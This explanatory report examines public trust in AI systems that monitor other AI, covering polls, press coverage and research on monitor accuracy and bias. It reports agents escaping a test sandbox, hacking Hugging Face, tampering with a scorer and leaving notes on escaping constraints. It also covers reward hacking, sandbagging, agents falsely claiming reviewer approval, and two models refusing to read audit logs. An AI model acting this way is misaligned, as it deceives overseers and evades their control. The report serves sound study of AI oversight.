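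People may also judge an organisation by its decision to use AI at all. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, had a voice bot interview 15 students about their use of AI, and then a researcher asked them about the experience. The students' trust depended more on how much seemed to be at stake and what using a bot signalled about the organiser than on how well the bot conversed. Several students brought up job interviews, which the researchers had not mentioned.

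By analogy, some people might take an AI overseer, however well it performs, as a sign that a laboratory does not care enough to pay for human checkers. The analogy is limited because nobody is slighted when a bot reads computer code, as a person can be when a bot interviews them. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts.

A larger study, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), found something similar about ownership. In it, 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers to open questions. Most could not say much about how AI companies differ. When asked about Elon Musk's ownership of the chatbot Grok, people gave answers that depended more on what they already thought of Musk than on the product. A few people remarked, unprompted, that even the builders of AI do not seem to feel in control of it.

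The same poll shows how much a concrete example can matter. People were fairly sceptical about AI in war when the question was general, but when the pollsters described how the American military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, the largest group expressed support. Besides adding detail, the example presented the speed of the targeting as an achievement. Support for an AI monitor would probably also depend on whether the example described it catching a dangerous fault or missing one.

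### What changes after discussion

Deliberative polls test the deficit model's other claim, that people become more trusting as they learn. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 poll about AI agents with 503 people from representative samples of the United States and India. Academics and civil society groups vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy. Participants discussed it in small groups on an AI-assisted platform and questioned experts.

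The participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion, they were open to these riskier uses if the agents had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as having to get approval before completing an action. Neither Stanford's announcement nor the summary in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives figures for opinion before and after the discussion, so it is unclear how many people changed their minds, or whether they would have accepted the same safeguards from the start.

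That condition conflicts with some forms of AI oversight of AI, which exist to remove the need for a person to approve each action. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of its coding agent, the AI reviewer dealt with 720 requests and only 3 reached the user. People who would let an agent handle their money because they expect to approve each payment may feel quite differently if a second AI approves the payments for them.

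The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that collects public views on AI, found an equally strong wish to approve agents' actions in the sixth of its Global Dialogues, which had more than a thousand participants. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error.

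An AI overseer that grants permission in the user's place goes against the participants' wish to be asked. But an AI monitor that alerts staff to errors could support their wish for a person to step in afterward, since someone or something has to notice the error first. The participants were describing agents that act for them personally, however, and they may care less about being asked when the agent is writing software inside a laboratory.

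The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another deliberation, held in October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, which made the design better suited to measuring whether the discussion, rather than something else such as that month's news, changed people's opinions. The law covers algorithms that make decisions about people, so the event is more relevant to AI judging loan applicants than to AI judging other AI.

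The most useful result for testing the deficit model comes from an earlier forum on chatbots. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found some substantial changes of opinion after discussion, and the gaps between people who used AI chatbots and people who did not generally narrowed. Both groups moved towards each other, whereas the users should have stayed where they were if the non-users' doubts had come only from ignorance. Perhaps each group had something to learn from the other, although people in small groups may also converge to avoid disagreement.

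According to a Tech Policy Press commentary on two of these forums, a recurring theme was that people were open to various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. Meta likewise reports that participants in the 2025 forum consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent. Under the deficit model, companies supply information to win people over, but these participants treated it more as something companies owe them, and they could still object after receiving all of it.

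Discussion may also change opinions for reasons largely unrelated to facts. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran an experiment with 181 people on policies such as the minimum wage, in which every participant saw decisions go against their wishes. Those who explored other people's recorded experiences considered the decisions more legitimate than those who did not. If a deliberative poll made people more accepting of AI overseers, part of the change might come from listening to one another rather than from understanding the overseers better.

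Who pays for deliberative projects may also affect their results. Malkin and Alnemr note that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned such projects, and six technology companies took part in the November 2025 forum. Outside vetting of the briefing materials reduces the risk of slanted facts, but the choice of question matters too. One of that forum's guiding questions was how AI agents should be used, which leaves less room for the view that they should not be used.

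### Likely misreadings of AI oversight

Little is known so far about what people imagine when they hear that one AI checks another. The four misreadings below seem likely. The first three are inferred from related evidence, and the fourth has been partly observed.

**A company's AI simply polices itself (inferred).** The public's distrust of AI companies makes this reading likely. It is partly correct, because one company usually owns both systems and is therefore judging itself. But people are still involved, since staff receive the alerts and can stop the work.

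**People may think a person reads everything (inferred).** This error makes oversight seem stronger than it is. People may assume that precautions exist unless they hear otherwise, as AI researchers did in an experiment reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The researchers considered a hypothetical company project to build an AI that they believed had subjective experience. About 54% supported the project when safeguards weren't mentioned, 56% when they were described as present, and 22% when they were described as absent.

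That experiment's subject is far from code review, and laypeople may assume less than AI researchers do. But if laypeople make a similar assumption about human checking, a phrase like "with human oversight" could make them picture someone reading every line, when in practice staff mostly read what an AI has flagged.

**People may assume the checking AI is independent (inferred).** Words like "auditor" and "reviewer" may suggest an outsider. Some people also separate an AI from the company behind it. Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, found that 55% trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. They might likewise trust a company's AI monitor more than the company itself.

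Americans may be less prone to this mistake. In a spring 2026 survey, 32% of them trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 56% trusted it not much or not at all (YouGov, 2026). But someone can think an AI is biased and still believe it is independent of its maker, so the survey is not conclusive.

**An alert means that an AI has rebelled (partly observed).** In research by Rapp and colleagues, novices interpreted a chatbot's nonsense as deliberate. This suggests but doesn't show that they would interpret a monitor's alerts the same way. An alert may instead be a false alarm or the result of a staff test. Experienced users tend to treat odd behaviour as a mere error, which could also mislead them, because an agent that rewrites a test to earn a reward is doing what its training taught it to do.

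Interviews could show how common these misreadings are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI assistants, is a partial model. In 12 half-hour interviews, the researcher told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, described how people sometimes keep working without checking much of what the AI has produced, and asked whether this matched their experience. In interviews about AI overseers, the description should come after the questions, because it would give away the answers. An interviewer could first ask people to describe what happens when a company uses one AI to check another, and then ask who made the checker, how much a person reads, and what happens after an alert.

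A deliberative poll could then test whether correcting the mistakes changes people's views. One group would read a short factual briefing, a second would read and discuss it, and a third would do neither. If the briefing alone made people much more accepting of AI oversight, misunderstanding was probably a large part of their objection. If they learned the facts and objected as much as before, a laboratory would have to address their objections rather than only correct misunderstandings.

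## How do the press and public debate describe AI watching AI?

Most people come across the idea of AI oversight in news stories, opinion columns and social media posts, whose writers often have only a sentence or two to explain it. Few will ever read a technical paper on the subject or see a monitor at work.

### The "superalignment" plan of 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build its automated alignment researcher. The team worked on "superalignment", the company's name for the problem of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2023) kept close to the company's account. It quoted the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who argued that people would not be able to supervise such systems reliably. It also described their plan to train the automated researcher, check that it was reliable, and stress-test it with models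 deliberately trained to misbehave.

Two days later, Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI forms team to control future AI ‘superintelligence’* (2023) gave general readers a shorter version, in which OpenAI would "create another AI to control a future AI". The article also covered the three steps, but it began with *The Matrix* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and it described the AI as a controller rather than a researcher. Unlike a researcher, whose proposals people can decline, a controller has power over the thing it controls. A reader who remembered only the quoted phrase might well picture two powerful machines in a contest, with nobody in charge of either.

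In December 2023, an OpenAI team published its first results on whether a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one. SiliconANGLE's *David versus Goliath reimagined* (2023) called them promising but mixed. The biblical comparison makes it easy to see why people might doubt that a weaker model can handle a stronger one. But it also presents supervision as a fight, when OpenAI wanted the weak model to guide the strong one.

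OpenAI broke up the team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left (Fortune, 2024). Transformer's 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* returns to the 2023 plan and argues that AI companies have in effect admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, is still hopeful. The article is more doubtful. It suggests that instructions could change as AI systems train their successors, like a message whispered from player to player in the telephone game. For example, "check your work carefully" could become "make your work look carefully checked".

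A reader commented underneath that this was "another compelling reason why the whole enterprise is a terrible mistake", and that few people even wanted it. The reader objected to building systems that need AI overseers, not to the overseers in particular, so a better overseer would not address that objection.

### The Hugging Face incident

Many readers learned of the subject through an incident in July 2026. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, the company's AI agents broke out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the agents were trying to get the test answers. By the time Kahn (2026) wrote *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI and outside investigators had published reports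 showing that more than 700 agents took part, and that they were mainly trying to tamper with the automated scorer so that it would not detect their cheating. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack.

Writers had little need to exaggerate the details, which Platformer, a technology newsletter, called "the stuff of sci-fi." It quoted Reuters, whose sources described notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. One source also told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. That detail matters more for anyone interested in AI overseers, but it is much less memorable than the notes.

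The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' improvised message board as the work of several AI "civilizations". Critics scolded him for treating the agents as people, which they thought drew attention away from OpenAI's lax security and monitoring. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, agreed that OpenAI should be held accountable for the incident but defended the metaphor, arguing that it helped people without technical training see why the attack was alarming. He is probably right about that, but the critics' worry also has some support. The study of manipulative chatbots described earlier found that people's explanations of the manipulation affected whom they blamed.

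After the attack, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help assess what had happened, but the safeguards on American models hindered this, so it used a Chinese one. Bomey and Sabin (2026) wrote in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that "AI investigated AI." The outside investigators also had to rely on AI to review the agents' records, and they found its analysis unreliable.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, drew that lesson from the affair. He cited an AI analyst that had excused an agent partly because it had "approval from the board", meaning the message board where the rogue agents were plotting. Albergotti compared this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job. The comparison hints at collusion, but the failure he describes is closer to gullibility, because the analyst had adopted the point of view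 of the agents it was reading about. His headline is also stronger than his argument, which is that today's tools fall short and that better ones may need investment on a scale only governments can support.

Kahn drew a similar conclusion about monitors that read an agent's written reasoning. He preferred security experts' advice to treat agents like potentially rogue employees, by restricting what they can access and watching the network for suspicious activity. He pointed out that companies do not depend on reading their employees' minds. Both writers took AI's poor record at reconstructing a finished event as evidence about AI monitors that watch events as they happen. Neither explained why failure at the first task should imply failure at the second.

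### More AI as the answer

By September, the popular press was covering AI monitors. In *Agents IA* (2026), the French technology site Begeek described a growing market for AI systems that watch and block other AI systems because agents work too fast for people to follow. Begeek found the paradox of putting one AI behind another almost comic, and warned that the monitors can be fooled too. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026), in Science News, reported research in which monitoring could fail when an AI's written reasoning was the main clue to its misbehaviour.

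Defenders of the idea were just as visible. Bomey and Sabin reported on 29 September that industry executives and researchers considered more AI the surest solution to the security problem. One unnamed executive compared writing rules for an AI to stopping a teenager from sneaking out at night. Parents can forbid leaving by the doors, the garage or the windows, but they would never think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. The comparison reasonably illustrates that people cannot foresee every way around a rule and could use help, but it leaves open whether an AI helper would act in their interest.

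Some of these defenders also have a commercial interest in AI oversight. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had just announced a platform for monitoring agents and quarantining them if necessary. Monitors also need computing power, and the analyst Brad Gastwirth noted that running them beside working agents creates "another inference workload that did not previously exist", which benefits a company that makes AI chips. This doesn't mean Huang is wrong, but it is relevant when weighing his optimism. Bomey and Sabin cautioned that people will still have to set the priorities and goals.

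Others reached the same view because there is so much text to review. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) begins with a social media post by the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who asked how anyone reviews "petabytes of agent activity logs". Hall and Thompson thought it "inescapable" that some models will oversee others. However, their own tests suggested that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not where someone must catch nearly every case.

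### Watchmen, foxes, homework and auditors

Writers on both sides rely on a few familiar comparisons. The examples below show how writers use them, not how often. Measuring frequency would require a large sample of articles and posts, and coders who agreed on what each comparison meant, since the same phrase can be about a company, an inspector or an AI.

**Who watches the watchmen?** This is an old question about accountability. Whoever does the checking can also fail or abuse the job, so someone must check them too. In *AI auditing AI*, a September 2025 commentary in Route Fifty, Alan Shark applies the question to AI overseers and asks "who audits the auditor?" He answers that a person must stay in the loop at some point, though he allows for a possible third layer of AI first.

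Robert Maginnis uses "watchmen" differently in The Patriot Post's *Who Watches the AI Watchmen?* (29 September 2026), mainly to mean the institutions that test AI systems and certify them as safe. He fears that a system able to hide its behaviour could pass their tests when it should fail, and he compares the testers to an accounting firm that overlooks an irregularity and an aircraft inspector who misses a defect. His argument is therefore about the testers' competence, although his title suggests a concern with accountability. This affects the remedy, because a second watchman helps if the first is lazy or corrupt but does little good if the same trick fools them both.

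**The fox guarding the henhouse.** This image is the harshest form of the complaint that the overseer lacks independence, because the fox wants what it is supposed to protect. Shark warns that without independent auditors, "self-auditing could resemble letting the fox guard the henhouse". But a few paragraphs later he writes that AI auditing AI is far from being such a case and may prove essential.

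Shark can hold both views if the fox is a company that inspects itself, since an outside auditor who uses AI tools would then not be a fox. But a reader who thinks of AI itself as the fox will not care who owns the second AI. Shark also worries that two models trained on similar data may share blind spots, which could happen even if the overseeing model had no motive to overlook problems.

The phrase **"grading their own homework"** is also about independence, but it implies a milder fault, because students may go easy on themselves without meaning any harm. Freedman and Hadfield applied it to AI companies on 8 August 2026. They argued that a company that builds a model also evaluates its safety, decides which failures matter and chooses what the public hears. They contrasted this with Boeing, which is not the only judge of whether its planes are fit to fly, and with drug makers and public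 companies, which face outside reviewers and auditors. Freedman heads the policy group Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, advocates outside audits. They want Congress to set up licensed organisations to check the companies' safety claims.

Their objection has little to do with whether the checker is an AI. It would still apply if a company replaced all its AI monitors with its own employees, and an outside organisation could address it while using AI for most of the reading. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* made a similar point to ordinary consumers in October, saying that outside experts could help investigate dangerous behaviour but the companies would still control their access.

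The blogger henryaj comes closer to faulting the AI itself. In *You've got it*, henryaj describes relying on Claude Code's auto mode, but worries that having one Claude model check another is "tempting fate" because models with overlapping training may have the same blind spots. The checking model may then miss an error without any intent to cheat. The post mentions that plenty of developers have an OpenAI model review what Claude writes.

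**The auditor.** Defenders like this comparison, which is the most favourable of the four. People expect a financial auditor to know the work, come from another firm and answer to professional standards, so the word suggests competence, independence and accountability. Shark wants AI auditing to meet all three expectations, and asks who would set the standards and whether anyone could certify the auditors. Hall and Thompson, writing in October 2026, use "auditor" for a model that reads logs and flags bad behaviour. They treat independence as a separate question, and plan to study whether a model can fairly judge another from the same company. A reader who sees only the words "AI auditor" may assume that its independence has already been established.

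Anyone who counted these phrases in news stories or comment threads could therefore mistake distrust of companies for distrust of AI checkers. Polls can lead to the same mistake. Coders would have to record who the "fox" is each time, and whether the writer wants a different overseer or no AI system to oversee.

### Checking machines or governing people

In November 2026, people began using the same vocabulary in a much bigger argument. On the 25th, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills relied partly on unnamed sources and partly on past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei had said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical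 cases". In 2024, he had predicted that AI systems would lead research teams and give orders to people and to other AI systems. Mills also noted that Amodei expected "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where people would make worse decisions.

Rival executives had already begun to object to such ideas, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended human agency. Among politicians, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". According to Mills, some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed a public backlash.

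Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said the report blurred the difference between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it carry out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. Axios stood by its reporting.

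That distinction fits some of his earlier remarks better than others. Driving is a task, even when lives depend on it, but an AI that gives people orders at work has a kind of authority over them. Most Americans told Quinnipiac they would turn down a job where an AI gave them orders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

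Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him. The charge has some force, at least on AI oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents with an AI checker that answers permission requests, and a customer could not tell from these products which chief executive had spoken up for human control.

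The November argument was barely about AI monitors, but readers could easily confuse the two subjects. Mills wrote that Amodei thought AI should "oversee research", meaning that it would direct scientists, not check another AI's work. Journalists also write of AI that will "police" or "control" AI, and of companies that "hand" safety work to it. Judging only by this wording, someone who knows just the headlines could reasonably mistake an AI overseer for an AI ruler.

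If an AI reviewer at the shop with the faulty payment program refuses to let the repair agent test its work on live customer records, it restricts a piece of software, and the shop's owner can overrule it. A bank's AI that refuses the owner a loan has made a decision about a person's life. A headline such as "AI gets the final say" would fit both cases. Under Amodei's distinction, the reviewer would be doing a task, while the loan decision would be closer to government, depending on how much say the bank's staff kept.

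The two subjects do meet where AI develops its own successors. Amodei treats this as a special case, in which progress could outrun people's ability to control it, and he wants to keep meaningful human supervision. If laboratories give most of that supervision to AI as well, the AI monitors will help determine which systems everyone else uses. People who worry about being governed by AI would then have good reason to ask about the monitors.

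## Are the public's doubts about AI overseers well founded?

Pollsters have apparently never asked people why they might distrust an AI overseer, but the press debate suggests at least five reasons: the overseer makes mistakes, it shares the faults of the system it checks, the two could go wrong together, someone must check the overseer, and nobody is accountable for the result. These doubts differ from the likely misreadings described earlier, because someone who knows exactly how AI oversight works could still have all five.

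### The checker makes mistakes

Most people who have used a chatbot have seen it confidently get something wrong. An AI overseer may repeat the same mistake across millions of cases. A laboratory with a faulty overseer could even be worse off than one with none, because its staff would be less vigilant.

Researchers have measured how often AI checkers go wrong. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, collected 10,919 logs of AI agents working on software and research problems. Its staff and contractors read about 2,700 of them and labelled any misconduct. This included reward hacking, such as rewriting a test to make it pass, and sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, for instance to hide a dangerous skill.

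In October 2026 Hall and Thompson reran METR's test with newer models as the auditors. With auditors set to wrongly flag 5% of the harmless logs, the best ones caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to read the logs. Hall and Thompson suspected that different instructions would have avoided the refusals, but kept the wording close to METR's so the results would be comparable.

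The figure for reward hacking is more convincing than the one for sandbagging, because METR's examples include 103 logs in which agents cheated without being told to. The sandbagging examples all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had instructed to underperform. METR then removed mentions of the instruction from the model's written reasoning. Many of these cases were obvious, and METR warns that some sandbagging may leave no sign in a log. In a more adversarial test, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the auditors could not reliably tell sandbagging models from harmless ones. An auditor would therefore probably catch less than 80% of the sandbagging by a capable model that was trying to hide it.

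Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 logs, 100 of which contain misconduct, and its monitor does as well as the best auditors did on sandbagging. The monitor catches 80 of the bad logs and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless logs, which adds 495 false alarms. Staff receive 575 alerts, and only about 14% of them are real. The general formula is:

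share of alerts that are real = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

Here c is the share of bad logs that the monitor catches, b is the share of all logs that are bad, and f is the false-positive rate. With c at 80% and f at 5%, the result depends heavily on b:

| Share of 10,000 logs that are bad | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
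| 2% | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | about 500 | under 2% |

Real coding agents may fall near the middle of this table. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used AI judges to examine 8,600 real sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%.

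The alerts save the staff a great deal of work, even though only 14% of them are correct. Staff who read the 575 flagged logs find 80 bad ones, while in 575 logs chosen at random they would expect to find about six. At ten minutes a log, reading the flagged logs takes about 96 hours, and reading every log takes nearly 1,700.

The same monitor can also give a good estimate of how common misconduct is, even though most of its individual alerts are wrong. If the company knows the monitor's error rates, it can correct for them:

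share of logs that are bad = (a − f) / (c − f)

where a is the share of logs that the monitor flags. In the example, the monitor flags 5.75% of the logs, so the estimate is 0.75% divided by 75%, or 1%, which is correct. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test.

However, the estimate is accurate only if the assumed error rates are. If the false-positive rate were really 6%, the monitor would flag 674 logs, and a company that still assumed 5% would estimate that 2.3% of its logs were bad. A company therefore needs people to read a random sample of its own logs, including ones the monitor did not flag, to find out how often the monitor is wrong.

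None of this helps with the 20 bad logs that the monitor missed. The company may be able to tolerate missing them if they show agents taking small shortcuts. But if one shows an agent copying customers' card numbers, a correct estimate of the average doesn't make up for missing it. The company can make the monitor more sensitive, but that causes more false alarms. Because of this trade-off, Hall and Thompson would use AI auditors to estimate how common misconduct is, but not to catch every case.

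A large company cannot tolerate a 5% false-positive rate. OpenAI's internal monitor raised moderate-severity alerts on only about 1,000 conversations among tens of millions of coding runs. At 5%, even ten million harmless runs would have produced half a million false alarms, so OpenAI must have set its monitor to flag much more selectively. METR found that AI monitors still have a lot of room for improvement when users can accept only a few false alarms. The number of alerts alone doesn't show how much misconduct such a monitor misses.

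### Would people catch more?

People who object to an AI checker's mistakes often compare it with a careful human reader. Real human checkers are less careful than that, especially when they have already seen a machine's assessment.

In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people judged answers from an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, right. They could research each answer online. Afterwards they were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This could be explained by automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

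Recchia and colleagues tested a remedy in a second experiment with 192 people. Half of the participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not more accurate overall. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, so anything that made people more doubtful could also lead them to reject correct answers.

Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI worked together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It usually beat both when the person was better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The average loss did not appear in the most recent experiments, from 2022 and 2023, so it may not apply to today's systems. But the pattern suggests that a human checker adds most where people are still better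 at the work, which is a shrinking part of what laboratories need to check.

Another problem is that people who watch an automated system get bored and distracted, and then struggle to follow what is happening (Faas, Uth and colleagues, *Don't blame me*, 2026). False alarms probably make this worse. In the example, staff see about six false alarms for every real one, and might naturally start dismissing them. If they wrongly dismissed one real alert in ten, the monitor and staff together would catch 72 of the 100 bad logs rather than 80. Reviewers at Anthropic have wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments.

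The objection is right that AI checkers make mistakes, but that doesn't mean people should replace them. In Anthropic's trial, an AI check stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, which suggests that replacing AI checkers with people could sometimes make oversight worse. People do have the advantage that they tend to miss different things from one another, while copies of an AI monitor are likely to share the same weaknesses.

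### It shares the other system's faults, or favours its own kind

An AI overseer may miss another AI's mistakes if both learned them from the same material, as two students with the same bad textbook might. AI models from one company share much of their training, and even rival companies' models learn from similar text. A critic can also suspect favouritism, since an AI may go easy on work that resembles its own.

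There is good evidence of favouritism when AI grades written answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 real questions from doctors. They used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the researchers compared its ranking with the other judges' rankings of the same answer:

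bias = average place from the seven other judges − place from the answer's own model

On average, the eight models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight showed this bias, including some whose answers were among the weakest. The bias was about half as large in longer conversations with simulated patients.

The most likely explanation for this bias is that a model prefers the kind of writing it would produce itself. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI judges gave higher ratings than people did to text that the judges found more predictable. Loyalty is probably not the cause, because the bias became slightly smaller when the researchers told the judges which model had written each answer.

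Better models are not necessarily fairer judges. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of almost equal quality, so that a fair judge would have little reason to choose its own. Several of the models that were best at telling good answers from bad ones still strongly favoured their own answers. The researchers used two other AI models to decide which answers were equally good, which is a little circular. However, the results agreed with human experts about 80% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

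AI judges can also favour answers from models related to them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias (2026)*, a study of models that judge answers about images, compared several models built on Qwen. In nine of twelve pairings, the judge favoured the related model's answers. This matters when a laboratory has one of its models check another.

The same weakness appears in ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it expects of staff. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. An AI that cannot recognize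 better human work would be a poor judge of whether it needs to improve.

These studies concern judgments of quality, such as which of two medical answers is better, and those are partly a matter of taste. An overseer often has to answer a factual question instead, such as whether an agent had permission to open a file. In one log from METR's collection, an OpenAI model altered the program that scored its work so that the work would always pass. Every auditor that Hall and Thompson asked, including OpenAI's own models, classified this as reward hacking, though one blatant case is little evidence of how well auditors would judge subtler ones.

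The bias is therefore most worrying in training, where graders score work that has no single right answer. A grader that scores its own style higher would reward an agent for imitating it, and the next model might then share even more of the grader's biases.

Shared blind spots are a bigger concern for monitors, because they reduce the benefit of adding a second one. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of the bad logs. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of the bad logs get past both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the second monitor misses half of the logs that got past the first, 10% get past both. If it has exactly the same blind spots, the figure stays at 20%, because the second monitor catches nothing that the first missed.

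The bias can be reduced. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average but left more than two thirds of it.

### The two could go wrong together

A darker worry is that the overseer might join in the misconduct it is supposed to report. Human inspectors can be bribed or come to sympathise with the people they inspect, and AI systems exchange far more messages than people do. If an agent and its monitor both began to misbehave, the monitor would raise no alerts, so everything would look fine.

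Some research shows that misconduct can spread between AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. Agents that followed the rules either handed in correct code and accepted the failed test, or pointed out that the test was wrong. Cheating agents broke the instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

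In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These agents were co-workers, not overseers, so the study does not show that a monitor would pick up the habit of cheating from an agent it was watching. The one experiment with an AI reviewer is mildly reassuring on that point, because the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing cheats that the reviewer had almost always rejected.

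The experiments also show the harm an overseer's mistake can do. An automated check had accepted the cheats because they passed the tests, and agents often gave that acceptance as their reason for copying them. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In the earlier example of the payment program, an automated check might accept a repair that only rewrites the failing test. Other agents at the shop could then copy it, and many might keep doing so after someone noticed the error.

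The results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than one of OpenAI's, so the ranking may depend on the setting. In one experiment, an honest agent's warning about the faulty test cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18. However, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Misconduct may spread less easily in other kinds of work.

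None of these experiments tested deliberate collusion, in which a monitor knowingly protects an agent. Some of the agents in Zhang's study falsely claimed that an AI reviewer had approved their work. Those agents deceived people about the reviewer, which may have done nothing wrong. The critic is right that two AI systems are not automatically independent, but this evidence falls well short of showing that they conspire.

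### Checking the checker never ends

One AI acts, a second checks it, and perhaps a third handles the difficult cases. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an essay on AI auditing, asks whether anyone can trust the auditor. Adding another AI to check the auditor raises the same question about the new AI, and a person who cannot understand the work can only guess whether the auditor is right.

But people can measure a checker's reliability without repeating all of its work. METR's staff established the right answers for a few thousand logs and counted how often the AI auditors agreed. They didn't have to read millions of logs or be cleverer than the auditors. Hospitals evaluate blood tests the same way, without needing an endless series of further tests to check each one. The chain of checkers can stop at one whose error rates people have measured and find acceptable. People need to keep measuring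 those rates, because the agents and their misconduct will change.

The objection becomes much stronger when AI systems do work that no human can judge, because people then have no reliable answers to test the checker against. In that case, laboratories might turn to recursive oversight, the chain of AI overseers described earlier.

Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how well such a chain might work. They had a weaker AI overseer play against a stronger AI that was trying to defeat it, and gave both sides ratings like those of chess players. The overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

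p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R − G) / 400))

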